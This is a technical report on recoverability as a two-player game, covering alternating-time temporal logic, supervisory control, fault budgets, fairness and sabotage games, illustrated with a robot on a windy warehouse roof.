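# Recoverability against an adversarial environment: game solving and controller synthesis

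## What it means to be able to return despite opposition

Recoverability is the ability of an agent to get back to a set of acceptable states after it has left them. Against an adversary, the agent must be able to force this return whatever disturbances or faults occur and whatever other agents do. Engineers face this requirement in factory cells, waterway locks and mobile robots. Computer scientists treat the problem as a two-player game between the agent and everything it does not control. Solving the game shows whether the agent can force a return and, if it can, produces a controller that does so.

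### A robot on a windy roof

A small robot inspects the flat roof of a warehouse and must be able to get back to its charging dock. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, with all the detail the question requires. Five states are enough here: the robot is at the dock, in a sheltered strip beside the dock, in the middle of the roof, in the far corner, or over the edge. A *transition* is a single step from one state to the next, and a *path* is a sequence of such steps. The *agent* is the party whose choices the designer can fix, here the robot with its control software. The *environment* is everything that determines the choices the agent does not control. On the roof that is the wind; elsewhere it may be component faults, people or other machines.

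The *home set* contains the states the agent must be able to return to, here only the dock. The *failure set* contains the states it must never enter, here only the state of being over the edge, which the robot cannot leave. In each step the robot makes a move while the air is either calm or gusting.

| Where the robot is | Its move | Next state if calm | Next state in a gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | stay | dock | dock |
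| Dock | drive out | middle | middle |
| Sheltered strip | drive to the dock | dock | dock |
| Middle | cut straight across to the dock | dock | over the edge |
| Middle | follow the guide rail | strip | strip |
| Middle | go to the far corner | corner | corner |
| Far corner | drive back | middle | corner (the wheels slip) |

A *strategy* is a rule that determines the agent's next move from what it has observed so far. For example, part of a strategy could be "In the middle, follow the rail; in the strip, drive to the dock."

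A route planner would easily find a path home from the far corner, back to the middle, along the rail to the strip, and into the dock. But the path includes a step whose outcome the robot does not control, and if a gust comes every time the robot tries to leave the corner, it never gets out. The middle of the roof is worse in one respect, because the shortest path home crosses the open surface, and a single gust on that path blows the robot over the edge. The existence of a path home means only that some combination of the robot's choices and the weather ends at the dock. Checking that a path exists is a sensible test when one party makes all the choices or when the environment can be relied on to help, but it is too weak when someone or something else determines part of the path.

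Treating the wind as an opponent covers every sequence of calm and gusts at once, because a strategy that reaches the dock against the worst possible gust at every step also reaches it in any milder weather. The word "opponent" is literal only where the environment contains a rival or an attacker. The drawback is that a very unlikely sequence, such as a gust at every attempt for ever, counts as much as a likely one. An engineer who knows that the wind drops every night can rule that sequence out, which changes whether the robot counts as able to return from the far corner. Disputes about recoverability are therefore largely about what the environment may do.

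*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) distinguishes closed systems, whose state completely determines their behaviour, from open systems, whose behaviour also depends on an environment. For any system, one can ask whether all its possible runs have some property, or whether at least one does. For an open system, one can also ask whether the system can make its own choices so that the property holds whatever the environment chooses. This is a question about a two-player game. Starting from a given state, a protagonist makes the system's choices at each step and an antagonist makes the rest. The protagonist wins if the resulting infinite path has the property. A *forced return* is possible from a state when the protagonist has a strategy from there that guarantees the path reaches the home set.

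A program that solves such a game returns a *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent has a strategy that meets the requirement, and a controller that carries out such a strategy. On the roof, the winning region is the dock, the strip and the middle. The controller is a short lookup table: from the middle, follow the rail; from the strip, drive in; at the dock, stay. The robot is in no danger at the far corner, but the corner lies outside the region, so it is useful to know before the robot sets out that the trip there gives up the guarantee.

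A system with five states can be checked by eye, but real systems are too large for that. *Extended Liveness Capabilities For Synthesis In CIF* (Beijloos, 2025) gives the example of the Algera bridge in the Netherlands, whose control software has to account for 8.4 × 10²⁵ possible states.

### Reading the formulas

Temporal logic is a notation for properties of paths. The operator □ means "in every state along a path", and ◇ means "in at least one state along it". The quantifier ∀ means "on every path from here", and ∃ means "on some path from here". So ∀◇home means that every path eventually reaches the home set, while ∃◇home means that at least one does. The formula ∀□∃◇home expresses *collaborative recoverability*, which means that on every path, in every state along it, there is still some path that leads home. In the widely used logic CTL, engineers write the same requirement as AG EF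 home.

The roof as it stands fails the test ∀□∃◇home, because the robot can cut across the open surface, go over the edge and have no path home. If that one move is removed from the table, the formula holds in every state the robot can reach, including the far corner, from which the robot still cannot force its way back. Neither ∀ nor ∃ can express a forced return, since ∀ gives the agent control over none of the choices and ∃ gives it control over all of them, including the gusts. The formula for a forced return, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home, needs a third kind of quantifier.

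Alur and colleagues give a practical example of this gap from the verification of the Gigamax cache-coherence protocol, the rules by which several processors share memory. The requirement was that no processor should ever be permanently shut out of a memory cell. The verifiers wrote it as ∀□(∃◇read ∧ ∃◇write), which guarantees only that the processors could always cooperate to let a given one read and write. A component that has some path to a state when examined alone may also have none inside a larger system, whereas a component that can force its way to the state can still do so there.

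*Model checking* automatically decides whether a finite-state model of a system satisfies a temporal-logic formula. Unlike testing, it covers every behaviour of the model. *Controller synthesis* takes a model and a requirement and constructs a controller under which the model meets the requirement, or shows that no such controller exists. For games the two tasks largely coincide, because a checker decides whether the agent has a winning strategy by computing one.

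### Where the question arose

Control engineers came to this problem in the 1980s through supervisory control. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys the theory, which concerns systems that change state when discrete events occur, such as the arrival of a part or the failure of a machine. The theory separates controllable events, which a supervisor can disable, from uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown, a lost packet or an external disturbance. A supervisor maps the string of events so far to the set of events allowed next, which must always include the uncontrollable events. It resembles a strategy, except that it can only forbid moves, not force them.

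Some states in such a model are *marker states*, which represent completed tasks. The system is *nonblocking* if, after any string of events it can generate, it can still reach a marker state. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a machine that is idle, working or down. Idle is the marker state, and because a repair takes the machine from down to idle, it can complete its cycle from any state. If the marker states are the home set, nonblocking is the same as collaborative recoverability for the supervised system.

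In their best-known example, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms with separate doors for each animal, and a supervisor can open or shut every door except one of the cat's. The supervisor must give the animals as much freedom as possible while ensuring that they never occupy the same room and that both can always return to the rooms where they started. The first condition defines a failure set, and the second a home set. If the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor confines the mouse to its room and gives the cat the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor confines the cat and gives the mouse access only to rooms from which it can come back. But a cat that shuttles forever between two rooms, through the door the supervisor cannot close, violates neither condition, because nonblocking requires only that the cat be able to return home, not that it do so.

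How much is lost by requiring only nonblocking depends on the environment. Ware and Malik note in *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events* that, for finite-state systems, nonblocking is equivalent to guaranteed completion under the fairness assumption that an event which is possible infinitely often will eventually happen. In the roof example, this means assuming that a calm spell will eventually come while the robot waits in the corner. An engineer may well accept this assumption for weather or for a machine awaiting repair, but has no reason to accept it for an opponent who gains from keeping the robot in the corner.

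Ware and Malik also show how the weaker requirement can produce a bad controller. In their example, a computer plays a board game, and the supervisor must prevent it from losing while keeping a win or a draw possible. If the environment can reset the game to the start at any time, the least restrictive nonblocking supervisor may let the computer enter positions where defeat is inevitable, because a reset would always open a path to a win or a draw. Ware and Malik therefore mark certain events as "progressive", excluding the reset, and count only paths made of those events. This prevents the supervisor from relying on a reset, but it still requires only that some path exists, not that the agent can follow it against resistance.

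Engineers at Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the Netherlands' main waterways, ran into a different weakness while using the synthesis tool CIF to develop supervisor models for locks. Beijloos reports that they added a rule against opening the upper gate while the lower gate is open. The resulting supervisor was nonblocking, yet the lock could reach states from which a gate could no longer be opened or closed. This happened because "gate open" and "gate closed" were both marker states, and nonblocking only requires that some marker state remain reachable. Version 10.0 of CIF therefore lets engineers require AG EF separately for each condition that must stay reachable. This fixes the home set, which had grouped states that the operators needed individually, but the requirement is still the collaborative one.

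Computer scientists came to the game separately, by studying programs that respond continually to inputs. In 1957 Alonzo Church had asked how to derive a circuit from a specification of its behaviour. In the late 1980s several groups argued that a program derived in this way must behave correctly for every sequence of inputs, which makes it a winning strategy against its environment. A related problem, receptiveness, is even closer to recoverability. A system is receptive if, after any finite run that has broken no safety rule, it can still meet its remaining obligations whatever the environment does. Alur and colleagues list these problems, together with supervisory control, as cases in which researchers had kept the old notation but given it a new, game-like meaning, and they propose a logic that expresses the game directly.

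The third origin is the theory of differential games, which Rufus Isaacs developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In these games, the state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed, which change according to differential equations that both players influence at every instant. The standard problem was pursuit, in which one player tries to force a capture and the other tries to prevent it. The problem of steering a robot to its dock while the wind pushes it away has the same mathematical form.

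### Recoverability as a safety specification

Requirements of this type can serve as safety specifications in a recent AI safety programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a *guaranteed safe* AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, a bound on the probability that it does not. In the roof example, the table of transitions is the world model, the ability to force a return to the dock is the specification, and the game solver is the verifier.

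Recoverability is only one candidate for that last role, but for a robot or a lock it is relatively easy to specify, by listing the states to which the system must be able to return. Much of the difficulty that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss lies in formalising words such as "harm", which is much harder. The advantage shrinks as the system can affect more of the world, because somebody then has to define an acceptable state of an office, a market or a hospital, and that again requires formalising such words.

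The scheme also treats people much as the game treats the wind. Accurate models of human behaviour are hard to build and harder to inspect, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model may specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. Similarly, showing that a fixed controller forces a return requires checking it against every possible behaviour of the environment.

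Any such proof is relative to the model, and even a small chance of error in the model at each step accumulates over a long task. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

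## Writing the requirement in alternating-time temporal logic

The formula for a forced return, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home, belongs to *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) and concerns one return from one state. But designers usually want the robot on the roof to be able to get back to its dock next week as well as today, and perhaps also after a bad move of its own. ATL has several similar-looking formulas for "the agent can always get back", but a system can satisfy one and fail another.

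### The model and the quantifier

Alur and colleagues interpret ATL over a *concurrent game structure*, which has six parts:

- a number k of players;
- a finite set Q of states;
- a set of propositions, such as "home";
- a labelling, which gives the propositions that are true in each state;
- for every player and every state, a number of available moves, which is at least one;
- a transition function δ, which gives the next state once every player has chosen a move.

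The roof game has two players, the robot and the wind, and five states. In the middle of the roof the robot has three moves and the wind has two, so δ has six entries there, including δ(middle, cut across, gust) = over the edge. Paths are infinite, so every state must have a successor. A robot that has gone over the edge therefore has one move, which leaves it where it is. Turn-based games are the special case in which only one player has more than one move in each state.

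A strategy is a function that maps each finite sequence of states to one of the player's available moves in the last state. Once every player in a group A has fixed a strategy, the *outcomes* from a state q are all the infinite paths from q that can result when the other players move as they like. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ holds at q if the players in A have strategies under which every outcome from q satisfies ψ. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is the same as ∃ when A contains all the players, because together they can pick any path, and the same as ∀ when A is empty.

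Whether a system is recoverable can depend on which agents are included in A. Jamroga and Bulling, in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*, describe two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides of a circular track with three positions. The carriage moves only when exactly one of them pushes. Neither robot alone can force the carriage to a given position, but the two together can, for example if one always pushes and the other always waits. The carriage is therefore recoverable if A contains both robots, but not if the second robot is treated as part of the environment.

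The definition fixes the agent's strategy first and then quantifies over every response, so it already covers an environment that sees the agent's current move before making its own. It does not let the agent see the environment's current move before choosing. If the robot can measure the wind before it moves, the model must include the measurement in the state.

If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home is false in a game where players take turns, the environment has a strategy that keeps the agent away from home forever. This can fail when players move simultaneously. Suppose a robot has one chance to leave by either of two doors, and an opponent locks one of the doors at the same instant. The robot has no strategy that guarantees its escape, and the opponent has none that guarantees its capture. Alur and colleagues give an abstract game of this form to show that an agent may be unable to enforce an outcome even though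 the others cannot prevent it.

In ATL, every temporal operator must directly follow a quantifier. Besides □ and ◇, the operators are ○ ("in the next state") and U ("until"). For example, safe U home means that the path reaches home and every earlier state is safe. The larger logic ATL* also allows several temporal operators under one quantifier, as in ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□◇home.

### Four requirements

The cache-coherence protocol from the previous section shows what the new quantifier adds. Alur and colleagues call the verifiers' formula, ∀□(∃◇read ∧ ∃◇write), "collaborative possibility". They replace it with "adversarial possibility", ∀□(⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇write), which requires that processor a always be able to eventually read and to eventually write, whatever the other processors do.

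The same substitution, with "home" in place of "read", turns collaborative recoverability into unconditional recoverability. Changing the outer quantifier gives two further requirements.

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative recoverability | ∀□∃◇home | From every reachable state, some path leads home |
| Unconditional recoverability | ∀□⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home | From every reachable state, the agent can force a return |
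| Repeated return | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□◇home | The agent can force infinitely many visits to home |
| Maintained recoverability | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home | The agent can act so that it never loses the ability to force a return |

A formula that begins with ∀□ covers every state the system can reach, including those it reaches only because the agent blundered, whereas one that begins with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□ covers only the states that can occur while the agent follows a well-chosen strategy. The difference is large if the game solver did not produce the software that will drive the robot.

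Repeated return is the only one of the four that needs ATL*, because □ and ◇ share a quantifier. In control engineering, *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) calls a system live if it will return to a marked state infinitely often, which is more than a nonblocking supervisor guarantees.

### Which requirement implies which

If the agent can observe the full state, unconditional recoverability implies repeated return, and repeated return implies maintained recoverability. Let W be the set of states from which the agent can force a return, i.e. where ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home holds.

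Suppose that unconditional recoverability holds at a state q. Then every state reachable from q lies in W. The agent first follows a strategy that forces a return home from q. Once home, it makes any move. The next state is also reachable from q and therefore lies in W, so the agent has a strategy that forces a return from there too. After each return, it makes another move and forces a return again. Each round ends after finitely many steps, so the agent visits home infinitely often whatever the environment does, which is repeated return.

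Now suppose that repeated return holds at q, and let f be a strategy that forces infinitely many visits to home. Let u be any state the agent can reach while following f. Only finitely many visits happen before the agent reaches u, so infinitely many remain on every continuation under f. The rest of f therefore forces a visit to home from u, so u lies in W. Since this holds for every such u, the agent never leaves W, which is maintained recoverability. Maintained recoverability in turn implies a forced return from q, since q is the first state on the path and so lies in W.

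The first argument combines many strategies into one, which requires the agent to know when it is home and which state it has moved to. Jamroga and Bulling show that combining strategies this way can fail if the agent cannot tell some states apart.

Unconditional recoverability implies collaborative recoverability, because if the agent can force a return, then some path returns. But collaborative recoverability neither implies nor follows from repeated return or maintained recoverability, so it does not fit into this chain.

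### Two graphs that separate them

Two graphs of three states each show that the converses fail. In each state at most one party has a choice.

| Graph | State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h (home) | agent | h or w |
| A | w | agent | h or e |
| A | e | environment | e or w |
| B | s | agent | s or g |
| B | g (home) | nobody | p |
| B | p | nobody | p |

In Graph A, h could be a robot's dock, w a landing, and e a lift that other people operate. The robot can ride the lift but cannot make it bring the robot back. W contains h and w, because the robot can force a return from either, but it does not contain e, because the environment can keep the robot there for ever.

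At h, collaborative recoverability holds because even e has a path home through w. Repeated return holds because the agent can stay at h or go back and forth between h and w, and this implies maintained recoverability. Unconditional recoverability fails because the agent can move from h to w and then to e. If the designer deletes the agent's move from w to e, leaving the environment unchanged, only h and w remain reachable. Both lie in W, so unconditional recoverability then holds.

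Graph B resembles a capsule that can stay in orbit (s), land once (g) and then retire permanently (p). From s the agent can force a visit to home by moving to g. It can also stay at s indefinitely and keep that ability, so maintained recoverability holds. Repeated return fails because no path visits g more than once. Both requirements that begin with ∀□ also fail, because p is reachable and has no path home.

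| Model and starting state | Collaborative | Unconditional | Repeated | Maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph A, from h | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Graph A without the move w to e, from h | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Graph A, from e | yes | no | no | no |
| Graph B, from s | no | no | no | yes |
| Warehouse roof, from the dock | no | no | yes | yes |

The row for e shows that a system can be collaboratively recoverable in a state where the agent can guarantee nothing. In the roof example, the collaborative requirement fails because of the move across the open surface, yet the robot can still return to its dock any number of times along the guide rail.

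State g in Graph B shows the difference between maintained recoverability and a single forced return. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home holds at g because the agent is already at home, but in the next step it will permanently lose the ability to return.

### Adding a failure set and a deadline

The formulas so far don't restrict which states the agent passes through on the way home. If "safe" means that a state is outside the failure set, and every home state is safe, then ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(safe U home) means that the agent can force a return home without entering a failure state on the way. In the roof example, this is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home, because a robot that goes over the edge never gets home. The two formulas can differ when the agent can enter a failure state and leave it again.

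Suppose that the roof had a skylight between the far corner and the dock, strong enough to carry the robot but forbidden to it. From the corner, the robot could force a return by driving over the glass. It could also stay safe forever by avoiding the glass and trying to drive back to the middle until it succeeded. But no single strategy does both, since gusts can hold the robot in the corner for as long as it avoids the skylight. So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□safe are both true at the corner, while ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(safe U home) is false. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) proves a similar result: agents that can meet a temporal requirement, and can keep a long-run average above a threshold, may not be able to do both together. A specification must therefore put "return" and "stay safe" under one quantifier, because listing "can return" and "can stay safe" separately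 does not guarantee that one strategy achieves both.

The larger requirements change in the same way:

- Maintained recoverability becomes ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□⟨⟨a⟩⟩(safe U home). This also keeps the agent out of the failure set at all times, because the inner formula is false in every failure state.
- Repeated return becomes ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(□safe ∧ □◇home).
- Unconditional recoverability becomes ∀□⟨⟨a⟩⟩(safe U home), which is very demanding. It holds only if no sequence of moves by anyone, the agent included, can reach a failure state.

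The implications proved above carry over to these versions.

A deadline can be written in plain ATL if time passes in steps. Home within one step is home ∨ (safe ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩○home), and each further step nests the formula one level deeper. From the middle of the roof, the robot can guarantee to be home in two steps by the rail but not in one, because the direct route depends on calm air. Alur and colleagues state such a requirement for a railway crossing, where the controller must be able to clear the gate in one step whenever a train occupies it. If "out of the gate" is the home set, this is unconditional recoverability with a deadline of one step.

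In a finite game with n states, an agent that can force a return can do so within n − 1 steps, so a deadline makes the requirement stricter only if it is shorter than that. This bound doesn't carry over to games with infinitely many states. If the environment can begin by choosing a delay of any finite length, the agent may be able to guarantee a return but not a return by any fixed deadline. For real-time systems, timed versions of ATL attach the time limit to the "until" operator. In *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025), a group satisfies such a formula if it has strategies that always reach the target within k time units, along a path on which the safety condition holds throughout.

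A visit to home may also be too short to be useful. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the resilience of a group of agents after a disruption by two numbers, the maximum time they may take to recover their optimal behaviour and the minimum time they must then maintain it. In this report's notation, the requirement is roughly ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇≤α□≤β home. There is a trade-off between the two, since agents that adjust quickly may soon have to adjust again. Graph B fails any version that requires the agent to stay home for even one more step.

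### When the agent may change its strategy

The formula for maintained recoverability contains ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ twice, and the two occurrences can refer to different strategies. At s in Graph B, the outer strategy is to stay and the inner one is to go to g. The formula is true there because ATL evaluates the inner part in each state without holding the agent to the outer strategy.

*Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, 2007) calls such strategies *revocable* and compares them to the variable in ∃x(x = 1 ∧ ∃x x = 0), a formula that is true because the second ∃x overrides the first. The paper's main example has the same structure as Graph B. An agent wants to be able to take control of a shared resource whenever it needs to, but in the model it can keep this ability forever only if it never takes control.

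They then define a logic with *irrevocable* strategies. Choosing a strategy removes all the agent's other moves from the model, and the rest of the formula is evaluated in the reduced model. In Graph B, an agent that commits to staying at s loses the move to g, which makes the inner formula false. An agent that commits to leaving, whether at once or after a thousand steps, ends up in p. Maintained recoverability therefore fails at s.

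Under irrevocable strategies, maintained recoverability and repeated return are the same requirement in every game. Ågotnes and colleagues show that once an agent has committed itself, its name can be removed from any quantifier nested inside, because it has no choices left. Maintained recoverability then becomes ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□∀◇home, which means that the agent follows one strategy and, at every moment, every possible continuation leads home. The agent therefore comes home infinitely often, as repeated return requires. The other three formulas keep their meaning, since none of them places a choice by the agent inside an earlier commitment by the same agent.

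Commitment also makes memory important. In plain ATL with full observation, an agent that looks only at the current state can enforce as much as one that remembers the whole history. But an irrevocable plan to wait one step and then take the resource requires memory, because the agent must act differently the second time it is in the same state.

Neither reading is wrong, but a controller in operation is an irrevocable strategy, as Ågotnes and colleagues point out. A team that proves maintained recoverability and installs only the outer strategy may have built a system that never returns, even though it always could. The team must also install the strategy that carries out the return and a rule for when to switch to it. Some later logics let the person writing the formula choose between the two readings. In *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts*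 (2025), an agent's strategy stays in force until a later quantifier names that agent again. An inner quantifier that names the agent therefore allows it to change strategy, while one that names nobody keeps its first strategy in force.

### Choosing a formula

The choice depends mostly on who will make the agent's moves. If the synthesised strategy will certainly make them, a requirement that begins with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□ is enough, and a requirement over all reachable states would fail because of moves that the strategy never makes. If a human operator, a learned policy or another team's planner will make them, only unconditional recoverability covers what they might do. Unconditional recoverability will often fail at first. When the path to the bad state consists of the agent's own moves, as in Graph A, an interlock that blocks the last move may repair the system with less work than a new controller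 would, but no interlock on the agent will help if the environment can cause the loss by itself.

The choice of formula also depends on whether the agent must return home or only remain able to. A battery that needs charging calls for repeated return. An emergency recall that operators hope never to use calls for maintained recoverability, and if the recall can happen only once, as with the capsule, the specification should include that limit explicitly. For a single recovery after a known fault, it may be enough to check ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(safe U home) in the states that the fault can produce. Collaborative recoverability suits systems in which every party wants the return to succeed, or in which a fairness assumption rules out endless obstruction.

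A badly chosen formula is often too easy to satisfy. At the dock, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home is trivially true because the robot is already there, and the strategy "stay" satisfies repeated return. At s in Graph B, maintained recoverability holds only for an agent that does nothing for ever. It therefore helps to read the strategy that the solver returns as well as its verdict. If the strategy never leaves home, or never uses the exit that it preserves, the requirement has left out the work that the agent is there to do. Another warning sign is a positive verdict from which nobody can extract a controller. This is normal for ∀□∃◇home, which requires that a path exist but does not specify who chooses the steps.

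Adding the task under the same quantifier, as in ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(□◇home ∧ □◇task), rules out idle strategies. Najib gives an example in which two warehouse robots must carry pallets from two loading bays, serving each bay infinitely often. Other traffic can block the aisle and send the robots to a recovery state, where a safety controller clears the way for the next attempt. No strategy based only on the current state can guarantee service to both bays, because the other traffic can cause the robots to neglect one of them. One bit of memory, recording which bay the robots served last, is enough.

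Najib's logic can also express a minimum level of service. Each delivery gives its bay 4 points, and each visit to the recovery state takes 1 point from each bay. If the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, robots that alternate between the bays still earn each bay an average of one third of a point per step, and no strategy can guarantee both bays a higher average. A controller that left the pallets where they were would fail this requirement, although it might pass a test of recoverability alone.

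## Choosing what the environment is allowed to do

A proof of recoverability covers only the moves the model allows the environment to make. No strategy wins if the designer gives the environment too much power, but with too little, the agent wins easily in the model and the guarantee is useless in practice. Without gusts in the table, the far corner of the roof would belong to the winning region and the dash across the open surface would look safe. If gusts could also blow the robot off the guide rail, the winning region would shrink to the dock and the strip.

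Overestimating the adversary can reduce performance, but it never makes a positive verdict false, because a strategy that wins against one set of environment moves also wins against any smaller set. Underestimating the adversary can make a positive verdict false, so it makes sense to start with a strong adversary and weaken it only where evidence justifies doing so.

### Disturbances and fault budgets

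The simplest adversary chooses from a fixed set of disturbances at every step. For a physical quantity, the set is defined by a numerical bound, such as a maximum wind speed. This model needs no record of earlier disturbances, but it allows a rare event to happen at every step. In *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) object that such an environment can violate the specification at will, but that a realistic model of when faults occur is hard to build and makes the game much larger.

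A *fault budget* allows at most k faults in total. The designer adds a counter of remaining faults to the state, which multiplies the number of states by k + 1. Somebody has to justify k, for example from failure rates and the length of the mission.

Neider and colleagues instead compute how many disturbances each state can withstand. In their games, a disturbance may override the agent's move and send the play somewhere else. The *resilience* of a state is the largest value α for which the agent has a strategy that wins whenever fewer than α disturbances occur, so a state with resilience k survives up to k − 1 disturbances. States that withstand any finite number of disturbances but not infinitely many have resilience ω, which is larger than every finite value, and states that withstand even infinitely many have resilience ω + 1.

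If gusts count as disturbances and the requirement is repeated return, the roof has the following values. The extra state "Crossing" means the robot has set off across the open surface.

| State | Resilience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over the edge | 0 | No path leads home |
| Crossing | 1 | One gust is fatal |
| Far corner | ω | Each gust costs one more attempt |
| Middle, strip, dock | ω + 1 | Gusts do not affect the rail route |

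The algorithm begins by giving 0 to the states from which the agent loses even without disturbances. It then alternates two updates. The first gives a state a value of at most r + 1 if a disturbance can lead from it to a state with value r. The second gives a state a value of at most k if the environment can use its ordinary moves to force the agent from there either to violate the requirement or to visit a state with value k or less. The second update matters when the agent could avoid a dangerous passage forever, but only by never getting home.

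The computation calls an ordinary game solver a number of times proportional to the number of states. Every finite value it finds is smaller than the number of states, so an agent that can survive as many faults as the model has states can survive any finite number. The core algorithm applies to requirements that do not depend on how a path begins, such as repeated return. Neider and colleagues handle other requirements by translating the game.

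### Faults that remove transitions

*Sabotage games* model permanent damage, such as a lift that breaks and stays broken, rather than a passing disturbance such as a gust. A runner moves along one edge of a graph at a time towards a goal, and after each move a demon deletes an edge anywhere in the graph. Gierasimczuk and Thoft (2026), in *Strategies in Sabotage Games*, express these games in ATL*. They prove that when the graph has at most one edge from any point to any other, the runner can win only if she starts at the goal or one step away from it. Otherwise, the demon waits until she is next to the goal and then deletes the edge she needs. So if an engineer lets the environment destroy one transition per step without limit, almost no system will be found recoverable.

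A limit on deletions makes the verdict informative, but the usual measure of redundancy does not predict it. That measure is the *minimum cut*, the smallest number of edges whose removal separates the start from the goal. It equals the largest number of routes that share no edge. Gierasimczuk and Thoft describe a graph with a minimum cut of two in which the demon needs at least three rounds, because the runner moves between deletions.

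The minimum cut can also overstate how many deletions the runner can survive, because it counts routes that she may no longer be able to reach after a deletion. Suppose that two one-way routes lead from the start to the dock, one through room A and the other through room B. No single deletion separates the start from the dock, but the demon can trap the runner with one deletion by waiting until she enters A and then closing the door from A to the dock. If another door led from A back to the start, she could return and go through B.

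### Fairness

In Graph A, the agent cannot force a return from state e, because the environment can stay there for ever. *Fairness* requires the environment to eventually take an option that remains open to it. This excludes the path e, e, e, …, the only one from e that never reaches w. On every other path, the play reaches w after finitely many steps, and the agent moves to h. With this assumption, the agent wins a game it would otherwise lose, although the graph and the agent's moves are the same.

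Alur and colleagues distinguish two versions of fairness. Under *weak fairness*, the environment cannot forever ignore an option that is continuously available, which is enough at e. Under *strong fairness*, it cannot forever ignore an option that keeps becoming available, even with interruptions. Their example is a sender that transmits a message, waits for an acknowledgement and retransmits if the acknowledgement is wrong. A correct acknowledgement is not available during each retransmission, so weak fairness would permit wrong acknowledgements forever, while strong fairness rules them out. Model checking for ATL takes polynomial time under weak fairness, but under strong fairness the time bound that Alur and colleagues give grows exponentially with the number of fairness constraints.

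Planning researchers make the same distinction in the framework of Cimatti and colleagues (2003), where an action can have several outcomes. A *strong* plan reaches the goal whatever the outcomes. A *strong cyclic* plan guarantees only that, from every state it can lead to, the same plan can still reach the goal. This is collaborative recoverability after the agent has committed to a strategy. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) proves that a plan is strong cyclic exactly when it reaches the goal on every fair path. A path is fair if, whenever a state occurs infinitely often, each of its possible successors follows it infinitely often.

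On the roof, "drive back from the corner, then follow the rail" is a strong cyclic plan but not a strong one. "Drive back, then cut straight across" is neither strong nor strong cyclic, because it can take the robot over the edge. Assuming fairness helps only when the agent can recover from a failure and try again.

The algorithm in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) shows which parts of a plan depend on fairness. It works backwards from the goal, looking first for states where an action makes progress whatever its outcome. When it finds none, it accepts states where only some outcomes make progress. These weaker parts of the plan depend on fairness because the agent may cycle in them.

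Apart from the case of an opponent who gains from obstruction, there are several situations in which fairness is unjustified:

- The fault is permanent, such as a valve that has rusted shut.
- The model omits the cause of the failure. If the wheels slip because the corner is icy, the tenth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first, although the model describes each attempt as a fresh choice.
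- The agent has a deadline or a limited battery. Alur and colleagues note that every finite beginning of a path can continue as a fair path, so fairness sets no limit on the wait.

The last point also means that no operating log, however long, can refute a fairness assumption. A probability is more useful where data can support one. If each attempt to leave the corner has at least a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, whatever happened before, the robot needs at most 20 attempts on average, and the chance that it is still there after 60 attempts is at most about 4.6 per cent.

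A planner can assume fairness for only part of the environment. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) describes a two-column grid where each vertical move takes the agent zero, one or two cells, unpredictably. The agent can cross to the other column only when the opposite cell is empty, and an adversary moves up and down to obstruct it. The planner treats the agent's imprecision as fair and the adversary's moves as unfair, and the resulting plan is neither strong nor strong cyclic.

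Rodriguez and colleagues also allow conditional fairness. In one of their examples, a robot removes an unspecified number of blocks from a pile each time. The pile eventually disappears, as long as the robot does not keep putting blocks back.

### Other agents

ATL merges everyone outside the agent's group into a single opponent, so in Graph A the people who use the lift count as a coalition trying to keep the robot at e. A guarantee against this coalition holds whatever those people want, but many useful systems would lack such a guarantee even though nobody intends to obstruct them.

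If the designer can rely on another party to help, they can add it to the agent's group. Gierasimczuk and Thoft vary the players' motives in the sabotage game. If the runner wants to reach the goal and the demon is willing to help, the question is whether the two can reach it together. If the demon wants the runner to reach the goal and she is unwilling, the formula becomes ⟨⟨demon⟩⟩◇goal, and the demon has to delete edges so that she cannot avoid the goal. An operator who must be able to recall a machine, whatever its controller does, faces a game of this second type.

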